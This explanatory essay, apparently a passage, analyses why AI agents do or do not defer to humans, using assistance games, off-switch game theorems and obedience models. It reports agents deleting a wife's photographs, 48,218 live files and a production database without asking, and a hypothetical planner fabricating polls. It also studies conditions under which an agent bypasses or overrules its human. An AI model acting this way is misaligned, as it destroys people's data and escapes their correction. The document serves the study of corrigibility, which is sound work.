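# Is an AI agent that stops deferring mistaken or badly motivated?

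## What counts as a failure of belief and what as a failure of motive

An AI agent is a system that acts on a person's behalf, for example by moving files, sending messages or running code. It defers to that person when it lets her decision settle what happens, either by asking before it acts or by accepting correction, including an order to shut down. Much of the theory of why an agent would defer comes from assistance games, mathematical models in which the agent serves a person whose preferences it does not fully know. In these models the agent asks because it is unsure what she wants. But this is weaker evidence than it seems that an agent which has stopped asking must be too sure of itself, and so mistaken rather than badly motivated.

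In a small example, a woman asks her AI assistant to tidy her laptop. The assistant deletes a folder of old drafts without asking her, but she wanted to keep it.

Perhaps the assistant meant to do what she wanted, thought the drafts were junk, and was sure she would agree. Or perhaps it wanted a tidy disk, so it did not care whether she agreed and gave no weight to her attachment to the drafts. Or it may have thought she would probably agree, known it might be wrong, and judged that a question was not worth her time.

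She has lost the folder either way, but the remedy differs. An assistant that was too sure needs better evidence about what she wants, or a better sense of how far its evidence goes. Giving the same evidence to an assistant that does not care would not help, and might even make it better at working around her. Its developers would have to change what it pursues or limit what it can access. If the assistant didn't ask because asking was too burdensome, it would be enough to make asking easier, for example with a list of proposed deletions at the end of the day, or to add a recycle bin so that the deletion can be reversed.

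*Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* (Landymore, Futurism) describes a developer who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and lost fifteen years of her photographs, which he later recovered from a backup. According to a screenshot, the agent reported that its script had deleted what it took to be a separate, empty folder. If that report is right, the agent's false belief was about the folder rather than the wife's wishes, and it could have deleted the photographs even if it had known exactly how much she loved them. In TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a coding agent made a similar mistake when it followed 614 folder links out of a test copy and deleted 48,218 live files, although its user had told it to leave the originals alone.

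A third incident is harder to classify. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes how an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a credentials problem, tried to fix it unasked, and deleted a database and its backups. The agent later said it had made assumptions without verifying them. That could equally describe an agent that was confident and wrong or one that gave little weight to checking.

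### Beliefs, goals and expected utility

Decision theory describes an agent by its probabilities, which measure how likely the agent thinks each possibility is, and its utilities, which measure how much the agent values each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In this theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

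The two sets of numbers serve different purposes. Beliefs are meant to fit the world and goals are meant to change it, a contrast that philosophers call direction of fit. An inventory of the woman's disk works like a belief. If it lists a folder that is not there, the inventory is wrong and someone should correct it. A list of folders to delete works like a goal. If a folder on that list is still on the disk, the list is not wrong, and the folder still needs to be deleted.

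Some invented numbers show how the three explanations differ. Suppose that deleting the folder to tidy the disk is worth 1 to the woman if she is happy to lose the drafts and −50 if she wanted them, that leaving the folder alone is worth 0, and that the annoyance of a question is worth −0.02. Suppose also that she answers truthfully and that the assistant abides by her answer. An assistant that is 99% sure she is happy to lose the drafts can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49 from deleting at once and 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 from asking first. It asks because her "no" would save the folder in the 1% of cases where she wants the drafts. The other assistants in the table each differ from this one in a single number, and none of them asks.

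| Assistant | Probability that she agrees | Utility of deleting if she objects | Cost of a question | Expected utility of deleting at once | Expected utility of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99% | −50 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Sure | 99.99% | −50 | 0.02 | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| Indifferent | 99% | +1 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Reluctant to interrupt | 99% | −50 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

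The sure assistant may be an example of *belief failure*, which is non-deference caused by wrong or badly calibrated probabilities in an agent whose goal is the intended one. Whether it is depends on her past behaviour and the assistant's other evidence. If that evidence supported only 99%, the assistant was *overconfident*, meaning that its probability was more extreme than the available evidence supported. An assistant can be wrong without being overconfident. If it is 99% sure about each of a hundred folders and errs on one, it has judged its own reliability correctly.

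The indifferent assistant shows a *motive failure*, which is non-deference that comes from what the agent ultimately pursues, whatever its beliefs. It assigns the same probability as the careful assistant to her agreeing. It would not ask her even if asking carried no penalty, because her "no" could only leave the disk untidier. Deleting at once would still score 1.00 if its confidence that she agrees were lowered to 50%, or to 1%.

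The assistant that is reluctant to interrupt has the right goal and, if a question would have disturbed her that much, no false beliefs. It took a sensible risk on her behalf that turned out badly, so a silent agent may not belong under either heading. If she had been idle and glad to answer, the 0.60 would have been a mistake about her, and the case would be a failure of belief.

A failure of motive need not involve malice. Hadfield-Menell's *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes systems that perform badly from systems that perform well at the wrong thing. His example of poor performance is the fatal crashes under Tesla's autopilot, which better computer vision could make rarer. His example of the wrong goal is a recommendation system that promotes polarising or addictive content because its designers told it to maximise engagement. Such a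 system isn't trying to cheat anyone, because it cannot observe the intended goal. Hadfield-Menell expects greater capability to make this second kind of failure worse, since a stronger optimiser finds more of the gaps between the stated goal and the intended one.

### Accident or misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, classes a harm as misalignment when the AI system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent, and as a mistake when the system did not know that its outputs would cause it. These categories do not correspond to failures of motive and failures of belief. Against mistakes, the plan recommends more capable systems, automatic checks on actions before they take effect, staged release, and keeping AI out of settings with extreme stakes. Against misalignment, it recommends better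 oversight during training and, in case that fails, monitoring and access controls of the kind a company would use against an untrusted insider.

So far this resembles the split between belief and motive, but Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. They count a harm as misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training, even when the system could not put that cause into words. This includes a model that training has taught to "honestly believe" that its developers are wrong and some harmful action is good. Their example of a mistake, where the cause lies in the surroundings, is a joke about death told to a user who, unknown to the system, is at a funeral.

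In the folder case, the deletion was a mistake if the woman had decided only that morning to revive the old drafts and nothing on the laptop showed it. If training had instead left the assistant convinced that users never miss old drafts, Shah and colleagues would have grounds to call the same deletion misalignment, even though the assistant wanted only to please her and went wrong through a false belief. They classify failures by whether examining the model would have revealed the problem, which is reasonable to ask in practice, but an agent that is "misaligned" in this sense may or may not have wanted the wrong thing. One of their scenarios contains both faults. An AI city planner fabricates polls in favour of a uniform layout, believing that residents would agree if they knew better, and it also pursues the adoption of its own plan as a long-term goal.

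### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell's remedy for faulty goals is to build systems that respond to uncertainty about what their principal (the person they act for) really intends, rather than giving them a goal to take for granted. The system must then find out what it should bring about. An assistance game formalizes this idea.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a current definition of the game. A human and an agent act in a shared world. The human's goal θ is drawn from a set Θ of possible goals, and both players know the probability distribution it is drawn from, but only she knows θ itself. At each step she acts, the agent observes her action and responds, and the two actions together change the state of the world. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, her action a_H, the agent's action a_R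 and her goal θ. The agent starts with the known distribution as its prior and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever she acts. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

In the folder case, θ could be the list of files the woman wants to keep. *AssistanceZero* (2025) suggests that for a programming task it could be the set of tests the finished code should pass. Earlier papers call these models cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, though Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he sees CIRL as the simplest of a wider class of models.

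*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares the assistance game with signalling games, in which an informed sender transmits a message and a receiver acts on it. A receiver may generally have interests of its own, but in the assistance game the receiver is the agent, and it aims to maximise the sender's utility.

That aim is the agent's *final goal*, what it wants for its own sake. Everything else it wants is a *derived goal*, something it wants because it believes that the final goal requires it. For a single decision the agent values an action a at

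Σ b(θ) · R(a; θ),

where b(θ) is its probability that θ is the human's real goal and the sum runs over all the candidates. The assistant has no independent taste for deleting drafts. It leans towards deletion because most of its probability sits on goals under which she would be glad to see them go. Shift that probability and the preference reverses, while the final goal stays where it was. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) even lets the human's preferences change from round to round, and the assistant's reward in each round is still whatever hers is.

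Suppose the assistant becomes certain of one candidate, θ′, under which the drafts are rubbish. The sum then shrinks to the single term R(a; θ′), which is also the utility function of a machine that wants θ′ for its own sake, with no regard for the woman. An assistant that is still uncertain can resemble such a machine too. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recalls a standard planning result that an agent unable to learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the candidate rewards were its one known goal. Its uncertainty can show in its behaviour only if it has a chance to learn, for instance by asking. When an agent stops asking, an observer therefore loses the best behavioural evidence of which kind of agent it is.

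*The Off-Switch Game* also treats two kinds of deference as one. The agent in its model can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off. Waiting therefore combines *checking in*, where the agent asks before acting, with accepting correction, where it lets the human stop it. An assistant on a real laptop can do one without the other. It might never ask about a folder but stop as soon as its owner tells it to, or it might ask and then go ahead whatever the answer.

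### The argument from silence to error

From this material one can build a short argument that non-deference is always a fault of belief.

1. The agent's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences.
2. An agent with that goal that is suitably uncertain about those preferences will defer.
3. This agent does not defer.
4. Therefore its beliefs are at fault.

The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues support (2). They trace a cooperative agent's incentive to defer to two conditions: the agent is uncertain about the human's preferences, and the human chooses well by her own standards. As stated, (2) omits the second condition and the downside of asking a question.

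The word "suitably" has two possible readings, and the argument must keep to one throughout, but neither makes both (2) and the step to (4) secure. If "suitably uncertain" means "uncertain enough to make asking worthwhile", (2) is close to a theorem, but the agent's failure to ask shows only that it was less uncertain than that, perhaps with good reason. If it means "as uncertain as the evidence warrants", failing to ask does show that the agent's beliefs were bad, but (2) becomes doubtful, because an agent with excellent evidence may have very little warranted uncertainty left and no reason to ask.

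Claim (1) assumes that the motive is sound. Without it, (2) and (3) show only that either the agent was not suitably uncertain or it was never trying to satisfy her preferences. The fact that the agent didn't ask does not by itself favour the first explanation over the second. Inside an assistance game, (1) is true because the modeller wrote it into the rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the agent has this goal "by design", and Hadfield-Menell described assistance games to Filan as first and foremost an analytical tool. For a trained assistant running on someone's laptop, (1) is a claim about that particular system and needs its own evidence. Deleting the folder without asking is, if anything, slight evidence against it.

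## How uncertainty about human preferences gives an agent a reason to defer

The careful assistant asked about the folder because the woman might say no, which would save her drafts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this reasoning in the off-switch game, a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### The off-switch game

The game lasts one round. The agent is considering a single action, such as deleting the folder, which is worth some amount U to the human. U is positive if the action would make her better off and negative if it would make her worse off. Doing nothing is worth 0. She knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over its possible values. She cannot write down her utility function and give it to the agent, so the agent is still uncertain about U when it has to choose.

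The agent moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human's decision. Acting at once bypasses the human, and the model does not distinguish here between deleting a folder without telling her and disabling an off switch. The agent and the human receive the same payoff.

| Agent's move | If she would allow the action | If she would switch the agent off |
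|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |

The human's policy in the game, π(U), is the probability that she allows an action worth U to her. A rational human allows every action that would benefit her and blocks every action that would harm her, so π is 1 when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. For a human who makes mistakes, π is between 0 and 1 for some values of U.

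The agent's doubt about U can be about facts rather than her tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent could know her utility function exactly, lack some fact that she has, and choose something she knows to be disastrous. The agent that deleted the wife's photographs reported that it had thought the folder was empty. If it had been unsure whether the folder was empty, it would have had the same kind of reason to ask, provided that somebody in the house knew what the folder contained.

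### The value of asking

If the agent acts at once, it gets E[U], the expected value of U. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it asks, it gets U when she allows the action and 0 when she doesn't, which comes to E[π(U)·U] on average. The value of asking is whatever this adds to the better of the two alternatives:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of the two differences, so Δ also equals

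min{ E[−U·(1 − π(U))], E[U·π(U)] }.

The expression before the comma measures how much better asking is than acting at once. It grows when she blocks harmful actions, for which −U is positive, and shrinks when she blocks good ones. The expression after the comma measures how much better asking is than switching off, and it grows when she lets good actions through.

A rational human blocks an action only when U is negative. The value of asking her is therefore

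Δ = min{ E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0), E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0) },

and neither quantity can fall below zero. This is Theorem 1. With a rational human, asking is never worse than the agent's best alternative, and it is strictly better if the agent gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the agent asks first, the human allows the action in the good case and blocks it in the bad one, so asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The difference, Δ = 5, is the expected harm her veto prevents, which is a loss of 50 one time in ten.

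The first half of the theorem has a shorter proof. An agent that asks a rational human gets the larger of U and 0, whatever U turns out to be. Neither acting at once nor switching off can beat that for any value of U, so the result holds whatever probabilities the agent assigns. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint on why an agent with a settled goal would treat human override as a loss, makes an exception for agents that defer out of uncertainty. It requires such an agent to hold calibrated uncertainty about its goal and to model the human as sufficiently rational. Theorem 1 doesn't require calibration if the human is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty. An agent that puts 99.99% on the good outcome when its evidence supports only 60% is badly overconfident, but it still does better by asking.

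If an agent with the right goal skips a question it would lose nothing by asking, it must either have ruled out one of the two possibilities altogether or expect the human to answer badly. Overconfidence about U is not enough to explain the agent's choice.

### When she makes mistakes

Suppose she mistakenly blocks the good action with probability e but always blocks the bad one. Asking then yields 9(1 − e), while acting at once still yields 4. The two are equal when e is 5/9, so the agent stops asking once it expects her to block more than about 56% of good actions.

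She might also let a bad action through. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the agent to hold any belief about U and the human to be more reliable about good actions than bad ones, or the reverse. What the agent should do then depends only on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and her reliability in each case. If she errs at the same rate e for both, asking yields 9(1 − e) − 5e in the example, and the agent stops asking when e reaches about 36%.

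How many human errors the agent can tolerate depends on how confident it is that the action is good. In the next table, the payoffs are still +10 and −50 and the human again errs only by blocking good actions, but the agent's probability that the action is good varies.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking a rational human | Δ | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
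|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The last row is a case of Corollary 1, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that asking is optimal for an agent that is certain of U only if the human is rational. If the agent is sure that the action is worth 10, asking yields 10 × π(10), which is less than 10 if there is any chance that she says no. If it is sure that the action is worth −50, asking risks her saying yes, so it would do better to switch itself off. Even with a rational human, the agent gains nothing by asking, since she only does what it would have done anyway, so it is indifferent and the theory doesn't determine whether it asks.

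In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove the main results again for an agent that learns the human's utilities from examples of her choices. They then add a penalty for communication. Any such penalty breaks the tie, so an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. An uncertain agent still asks a rational human if the value of asking exceeds the penalty.

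They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent saw thirty noisy comparisons and had to decide whether to adopt a new option, keep the old one, or let the human choose. An agent that kept only a single best estimate of her utilities, as a standard neural network would, never let her choose. Agents that tracked their uncertainty with one of three approximate methods sometimes let her choose, and the choice of method made little difference. This illustrates Corollary 1, because the simulated human made mistakes and an agent with a single estimate behaves as if that estimate were certain, however little data it is based on.

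### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the reasoning behind Theorem 1 is exactly analogous to an older theorem about the value of information. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a proof that a person who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

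Good's proof uses one inequality. Let f(j, k) be the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases where the observation has result k. A person who chooses without looking must take the same act whatever the result would have been, so the highest expected utility she can get is max_j Σ_k f(j, k). If she looks first, she can take the best act for each result, which gives Σ_k max_j f(j, k). This is at least as large, because she could still take the same act for every result. It is strictly larger unless a single act is best for every result.

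In the +10/−50 example, the observation is the human's answer.

| | She would say yes | She would say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 9 | −5 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice for each answer | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An agent that doesn't ask has to settle for one of the first two rows. By asking it gets the third.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* lists the assumptions behind Good's theorem: the observation is free, the person maximises expected utility, and she updates by Bayes' rule on exactly what she has observed. The paper describes someone who glances at a clock with sixty unmarked positions and can only narrow the hand down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Wherever the hand is, the glance makes the wrong answer look more likely when the question is whether the position is odd or even, so a person about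 to bet on that question would do better not to look.

They defend a more modest principle, Conditionality, which says that an agent should make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. The agent need not learn the answer itself. For example, it could program a computer to choose which way to bet based on a fact that the computer can detect and the agent can't. Similarly, in the off-switch game, asking a rational human ties the action to whether U is positive, and the agent would gain from this even if it never found out what she had decided. Cases like the clock, in which someone learns something misleading and then acts on it, therefore don't undermine Theorem 1.

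*Deference Done Better* (2021) similarly treats deferring to an expert as preferring to decide by her opinions rather than one's own. In the off-switch game, the agent defers to the human on only one decision, and it does so because her choice will reflect something it doesn't know.

The agent would have no reason to defer if the human's choice didn't depend on U. Suppose a random device allows the action with probability p, regardless of U. Asking it yields p × E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U], so asking can't beat the better of switching off, which yields 0, and acting, which yields E[U]. In the example, a rational human says yes 90% of the time, and asking her yields 9. A device that says yes at random 90% of the time yields only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, less than the 4 the agent would get by acting without asking. So an agent that thinks the human is as likely to press the switch when things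 are going well as when they are going badly has no reason to protect her access to it.

### A human who errs more on close calls

Real people fall somewhere between the rational human and the random device, and they tend to make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues capture this with a *noisily rational* human, who allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

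The number β measures how unreliable she is. As it approaches 0 she becomes rational, and as it grows her choices get closer to coin tosses. With β at 10, she allows an action worth +10 about 73% of the time and an action worth −50 less than 1% of the time.

If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then by Theorem 2 the value of asking is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

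C is a correction, in which the human overrides what the agent would have done on its own. If μ is positive, the agent would have acted, so a correction is a veto. If μ is negative, the agent would have switched itself off, so a correction is permission to go ahead. The product |μ|·Pr(C) would be the agent's expected loss if corrections were random, because each one would replace its best guess with an alternative that is worse by |μ| on average.

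The agent weighs this loss against the gain from her judgement, σ²·E[π′(U)]. The slope π′ measures how quickly she becomes more likely to allow an action as it gets better for her. Because the variance σ² multiplies the slope, the gain is large when her choices follow her interests closely and the agent has a lot to learn from them. For a noisily rational human, the slope equals π(1 − π)/β, so it is small when she is very erratic or when the agent can already predict her answer.

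The formula follows from a standard identity for normal distributions, E[U·π(U)] = μ·E[π(U)] + σ²·E[π′(U)], whose left-hand side is the payoff from asking. The agent's best alternative is worth μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise. Subtracting this from the payoff leaves the variance term and a second term, which is −μ(1 − E[π(U)]) if μ is positive and μ·E[π(U)] otherwise. In both cases, the second term equals −|μ| times the probability of a correction.

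The +10/−50 gamble has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 18. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives these approximate values:

| β | Gain from her judgement | Loss from corrections | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational) | 7.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 1.9 | 1.9 | about 0 |

The agent keeps asking until β reaches about 40, when she would allow an action worth −50 more than a fifth of the time. But if the agent were more confident, with a standard deviation of 1.8 instead of 18, Δ would be about −1.5 at β = 10, and the agent would act without asking her. The case for asking is weakest when the agent is confident and the human is erratic, so on this account it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone.

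When μ is 0, the agent has no best guess about whether the action would be good or bad for the human, so asking her is optimal however noisy her choices are. If she were on average more likely to press the switch as the action got better for her, Δ would be negative for every μ and σ.

### Why more uncertainty is not always better

Doubt gives the agent a reason to ask, so a designer might want to increase it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs an agent for customers she has never met. She knows how U varies among them, and each customer will give the agent a noisy indication of their own U. The designer could make the agent more doubtful by having it treat these indications as noisier than they are.

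In their calculations, the agent's incentive to wait rises with its uncertainty. The value it produces for customers also rises at first, but falls once the agent is more uncertain than a correct Bayesian update would make it. The fall is steeper when the agent has more actions to choose from. They conclude in Remark 2 that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

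Extra doubt does no harm when the agent has one possible action, asking carries no penalty and the human never errs, because asking is then the best move anyway. It can do harm if she makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly blocks 60% of good actions in the +10/−50 example, so that acting yields 4 on average and asking yields 3.6. If the designer had lowered the agent's probability of the good outcome from 90% to 80%, the agent would value acting at −2 and asking at 3.2. It would therefore ask, leaving its customer worse off by 0.4 on average.

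Extra doubt also makes an agent less useful when it has to choose *which* action to propose. Suppose an assistant is tidying its owner's laptop and has no idea which of a hundred folders she might want deleted. It can ask her about any of them, and her answers will keep it from deleting the ones she wants, but she could have done the job faster herself.

### The goal is an assumption

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, point out that these results assume the two players share one payoff, asking questions doesn't reduce that payoff, both players know the rules of the game, and the human knows everything the agent knows. When they drop the last assumption, acting without asking can be optimal even with a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their model the human's decision is the agent's only source of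 information about her goal.

Most of these assumptions are about the situation, but the shared payoff is an assumption about the agent itself. Because the modeller stipulates the shared payoff, the theorems cannot show that a real agent has the right goal.

Without the shared payoff, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the +10/−50 example is unchanged except that the agent, like the indifferent assistant, values the action at 10 whether or not it is good for her. Acting at once now gives the agent 10, while asking gives it 9 on average, because she will refuse one time in ten. The value of asking is therefore −1, and being less sure what she wants would lower it further, because the agent would then expect more refusals.

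In general, an agent with its own utility V would value asking at E[π(U)·V] − max{E[V], 0}. Theorem 1 holds because V equals U, so a rational human blocks exactly the actions the agent would want blocked.

An agent may also ask permission without having the right goal. Suppose the agent that values the action at 10 regardless of her preferences expected a penalty of 2 for acting without permission. Acting would then give it 8 and asking would still give it 9, so it would ask. It would also respect her refusal if the penalty for overriding her were greater than 10.

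## When wrong beliefs stop an agent from asking

Suppose the agent has the intended goal and cares only about what the human wants. If it still acts without asking, it must expect her answer to be worth no more than the trouble of asking. False beliefs could lead it to expect this in three ways. It may misjudge how good or bad the action would be for her, misjudge how well she would answer, or leave her actual preferences out of the possibilities it considers.

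### Overconfidence alone is not enough

In the +10/−50 example, suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of the bad outcome but the agent believes the chance is 1%. It values acting at 9.4 and asking at 9.9. Because it is overconfident, it expects to gain only 0.5 from asking instead of 5, but it still asks a reliable human if asking has no downside.

Now suppose that asking a question lowers the payoff by 1. The overconfident agent values asking at 8.9, less than it values acting, so it acts at once. A calibrated agent would value asking at 8 and acting at 4, so it would ask. The human therefore gets 4 less on average when the overconfident agent doesn't ask.

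A low opinion of her answers can also stop the agent from asking. If it thinks she wrongly blocks one good action in ten, it values asking at 9.9 × 0.9 = 8.91, which is less than the 9.4 it expects from acting without asking. The agent stops asking once it puts her error rate above about 5%. A calibrated agent would still ask at a 10% error rate, because its limit is 56%.

With a reliable human, overconfidence changes whether the agent asks only if the penalty for asking is between 0.5 and 5. Below 0.5 both agents ask, and above 5 neither does. If the penalty is 6, for example, the overconfident agent's false belief isn't the reason it stays silent.

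Reducing what an overconfident agent loses by asking can therefore sometimes get it to ask, even if its belief stays uncorrected. Benavoli and colleagues similarly conclude from their signalling game that a human who wants to keep her off switch should not penalise messages to the agent.

### Too much certainty from too little data

In one of their examples, a cook compares pairs of risottos that differ only in the amount of butter and tells the agent which one she prefers in each pair. The agent starts with a broad probability distribution over the curves that could describe her taste, and each comparison narrows it. Suppose the agent then considers replacing her usual recipe with a new one. When she compares recipes, she judges each with a random error of standard deviation σ.

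Let m be how much better the agent expects the new recipe to be, and let s be the standard deviation of its belief about that difference. The payoffs that Benavoli and colleagues derive then simplify to a value of asking of

Δ = (s²/S)·φ(m/S) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/S), where S = √(s² + 2σ²).

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. As in the off-switch game, an agent that is uncertain always gains by asking a cook who judges perfectly (σ = 0), and one that is certain (s = 0) always loses by asking a cook who makes mistakes.

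Suppose m and σ are both 1. An agent with s = 2 has a Δ of about 0.26 and asks her. An agent with s = 1 has a Δ of about −0.09 and changes the recipe without asking. For an agent that is certain, Δ is about −0.24. If the cook's comparisons support an s of 2 and the agent acts as if it were 1, overconfidence stops it from asking, even though asking carries no penalty.

The formula includes the agent's beliefs about the recipe but not the recipe's actual quality. Benavoli and colleagues assume that both players know the prior, so in their game an agent that is certain is also right. But they point out that the result depends only on whether the agent is certain. An agent that is certain but wrong will therefore change the recipe without asking, just as it would if it were right, so people can't tell whether it is right from the fact that it didn't ask.

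### Misjudging the human

An agent can also fail to ask because it misjudges the person, even if it assesses the action correctly. Suppose it correctly gives the bad outcome a 10% chance, but believes the person blocks two thirds of good actions when the true rate is 5%. It values asking at 3 and acting at 4, so it acts, although asking would have been worth 8.55.

The way developers collect data could encourage this mistake. When they train language models on human preferences, they usually make an annotator pick one of two answers, even if she can't rank them because each is better in its own way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that this makes her look irrational, since she may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. An agent that treats such reversals as errors could then trust her judgment too little on questions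 where she has a firm view. The paper proposes letting her leave options unranked and having the agent learn several utility functions for her instead of one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a robot that misunderstands why its human partner acts as she does. The two are building a shape out of blocks, and each has one block left to place. She wants both blocks at the side, but the robot thinks she may want one at the side and one on top. It assumes that she places blocks as she would if she were building alone. Someone building alone who wanted one block in each position could fill either position first, so the robot calculates that, if this is her plan, she is equally likely to start with the side or the top.

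She places her block at the side. If the robot's prior probability for her real plan was b, Bayes' rule raises it to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

The robot's prior of 20% rises to 33%, so it still thinks she probably wants one block in each position, and it puts its block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, both of her moves lead to the wrong shape, however rational the robot assumes she is.

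A robot does better if it expects her to choose her move with its reaction in mind. It reasons that if she had wanted one block in each position, she would have put hers on top, where it could not be mistaken for the other plan. If she puts it at the side instead, the robot concludes that she must want both there. If she is rational, this robot can recover from any prior that doesn't rule her plan out. The 20% may have been a fair reading of the evidence for both robots, but they differ in what they believe about how she chooses.

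### When disobeying her is in her interest

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot whose owner sometimes gives the wrong order. In each round she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. She gives these orders whether or not the robot asks, so the study is about accepting correction rather than checking in.

The robot and the human share a reward, which is a weighted sum of the action's features. Only the human knows the weights, θ. She is noisily rational, meaning that the probability that she orders an action is proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the action's value to her and β again measures her unreliability. The robot tries to infer θ from her orders, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The general model is a supervision POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard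 model of planning with hidden information), in which one round can affect the next. The analysis mostly uses a simpler version in which rounds can't affect each other.

Milli and colleagues define the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, Δ, as the extra reward it can expect from not deferring, compared with following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it must sometimes disobey to gain anything.

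By the paper's Theorem 1, the best robot averages θ over the values it still considers possible given her orders so far, then takes the best action for that average. On average, this is never worse than obeying. By Theorem 2, any robot whose estimate of θ converges on the truth approaches the largest possible advantage over obeying, and in the limit it follows her orders only when they are optimal. If she is more erratic, the eventual advantage is larger, but the robot takes longer to reach it because her orders are noisier evidence.

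The best robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational (Theorem 3). When a rational human orders an action, the robot can rule out every θ under which some other action would have been better. The action she orders is best for every remaining θ, so it is also best for their average. If she makes mistakes, however, even a robot with the right goal and accurate beliefs will sometimes overrule her, so disobedience in this model is not by itself a sign of false beliefs.

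The robot's early behaviour depends on how it estimates θ. A *maximum-likelihood* robot ignores its prior and uses whichever θ makes her orders most probable. Theorem 4 shows that, with a suitable limit on the size of θ, this robot follows her first order if some θ could make that order best, or if at least one other robot that acts on an estimate of θ would follow it. A robot that uses the average θ may not follow the first order in these cases, because a strong prior can outweigh a single order.

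In the simulations, each robot chose among ten actions, each with ten features. Milli and colleagues set β to 2 and drew θ and the features at random from normal distributions. The maximum-likelihood robot earned more than an obedient one, and its advantage approached the largest possible. Its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed the human's order only when that order was best.

The robot may also be wrong about β, which represents how rational the person is. By Theorem 5, the maximum-likelihood robot still takes the same actions as it would with the correct β. The error multiplies its estimate of her preferences, θ, by a constant, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A wrong β can change the behaviour of a robot that uses the average θ, because the more random it thinks she is, the more it relies on its prior. If it underrates her rationality, it may therefore overrule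 good orders because of what it believed before she gave them.

This protection does not extend to the off-switch game, where the agent has to decide whether her answer is worth waiting for. That decision depends on how often she makes mistakes as well as on how the actions rank.

### Preferences the agent has left out

All of this assumes that the robot knows which features she cares about. Suppose instead that an assistant must delete one of three folders and describes them only by size and age.

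| Folder | Size | Age | Finished project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 GB | 1 year | No |
| B | 2 GB | 2 years | Yes |
| C | 3 GB | 3 years | No |

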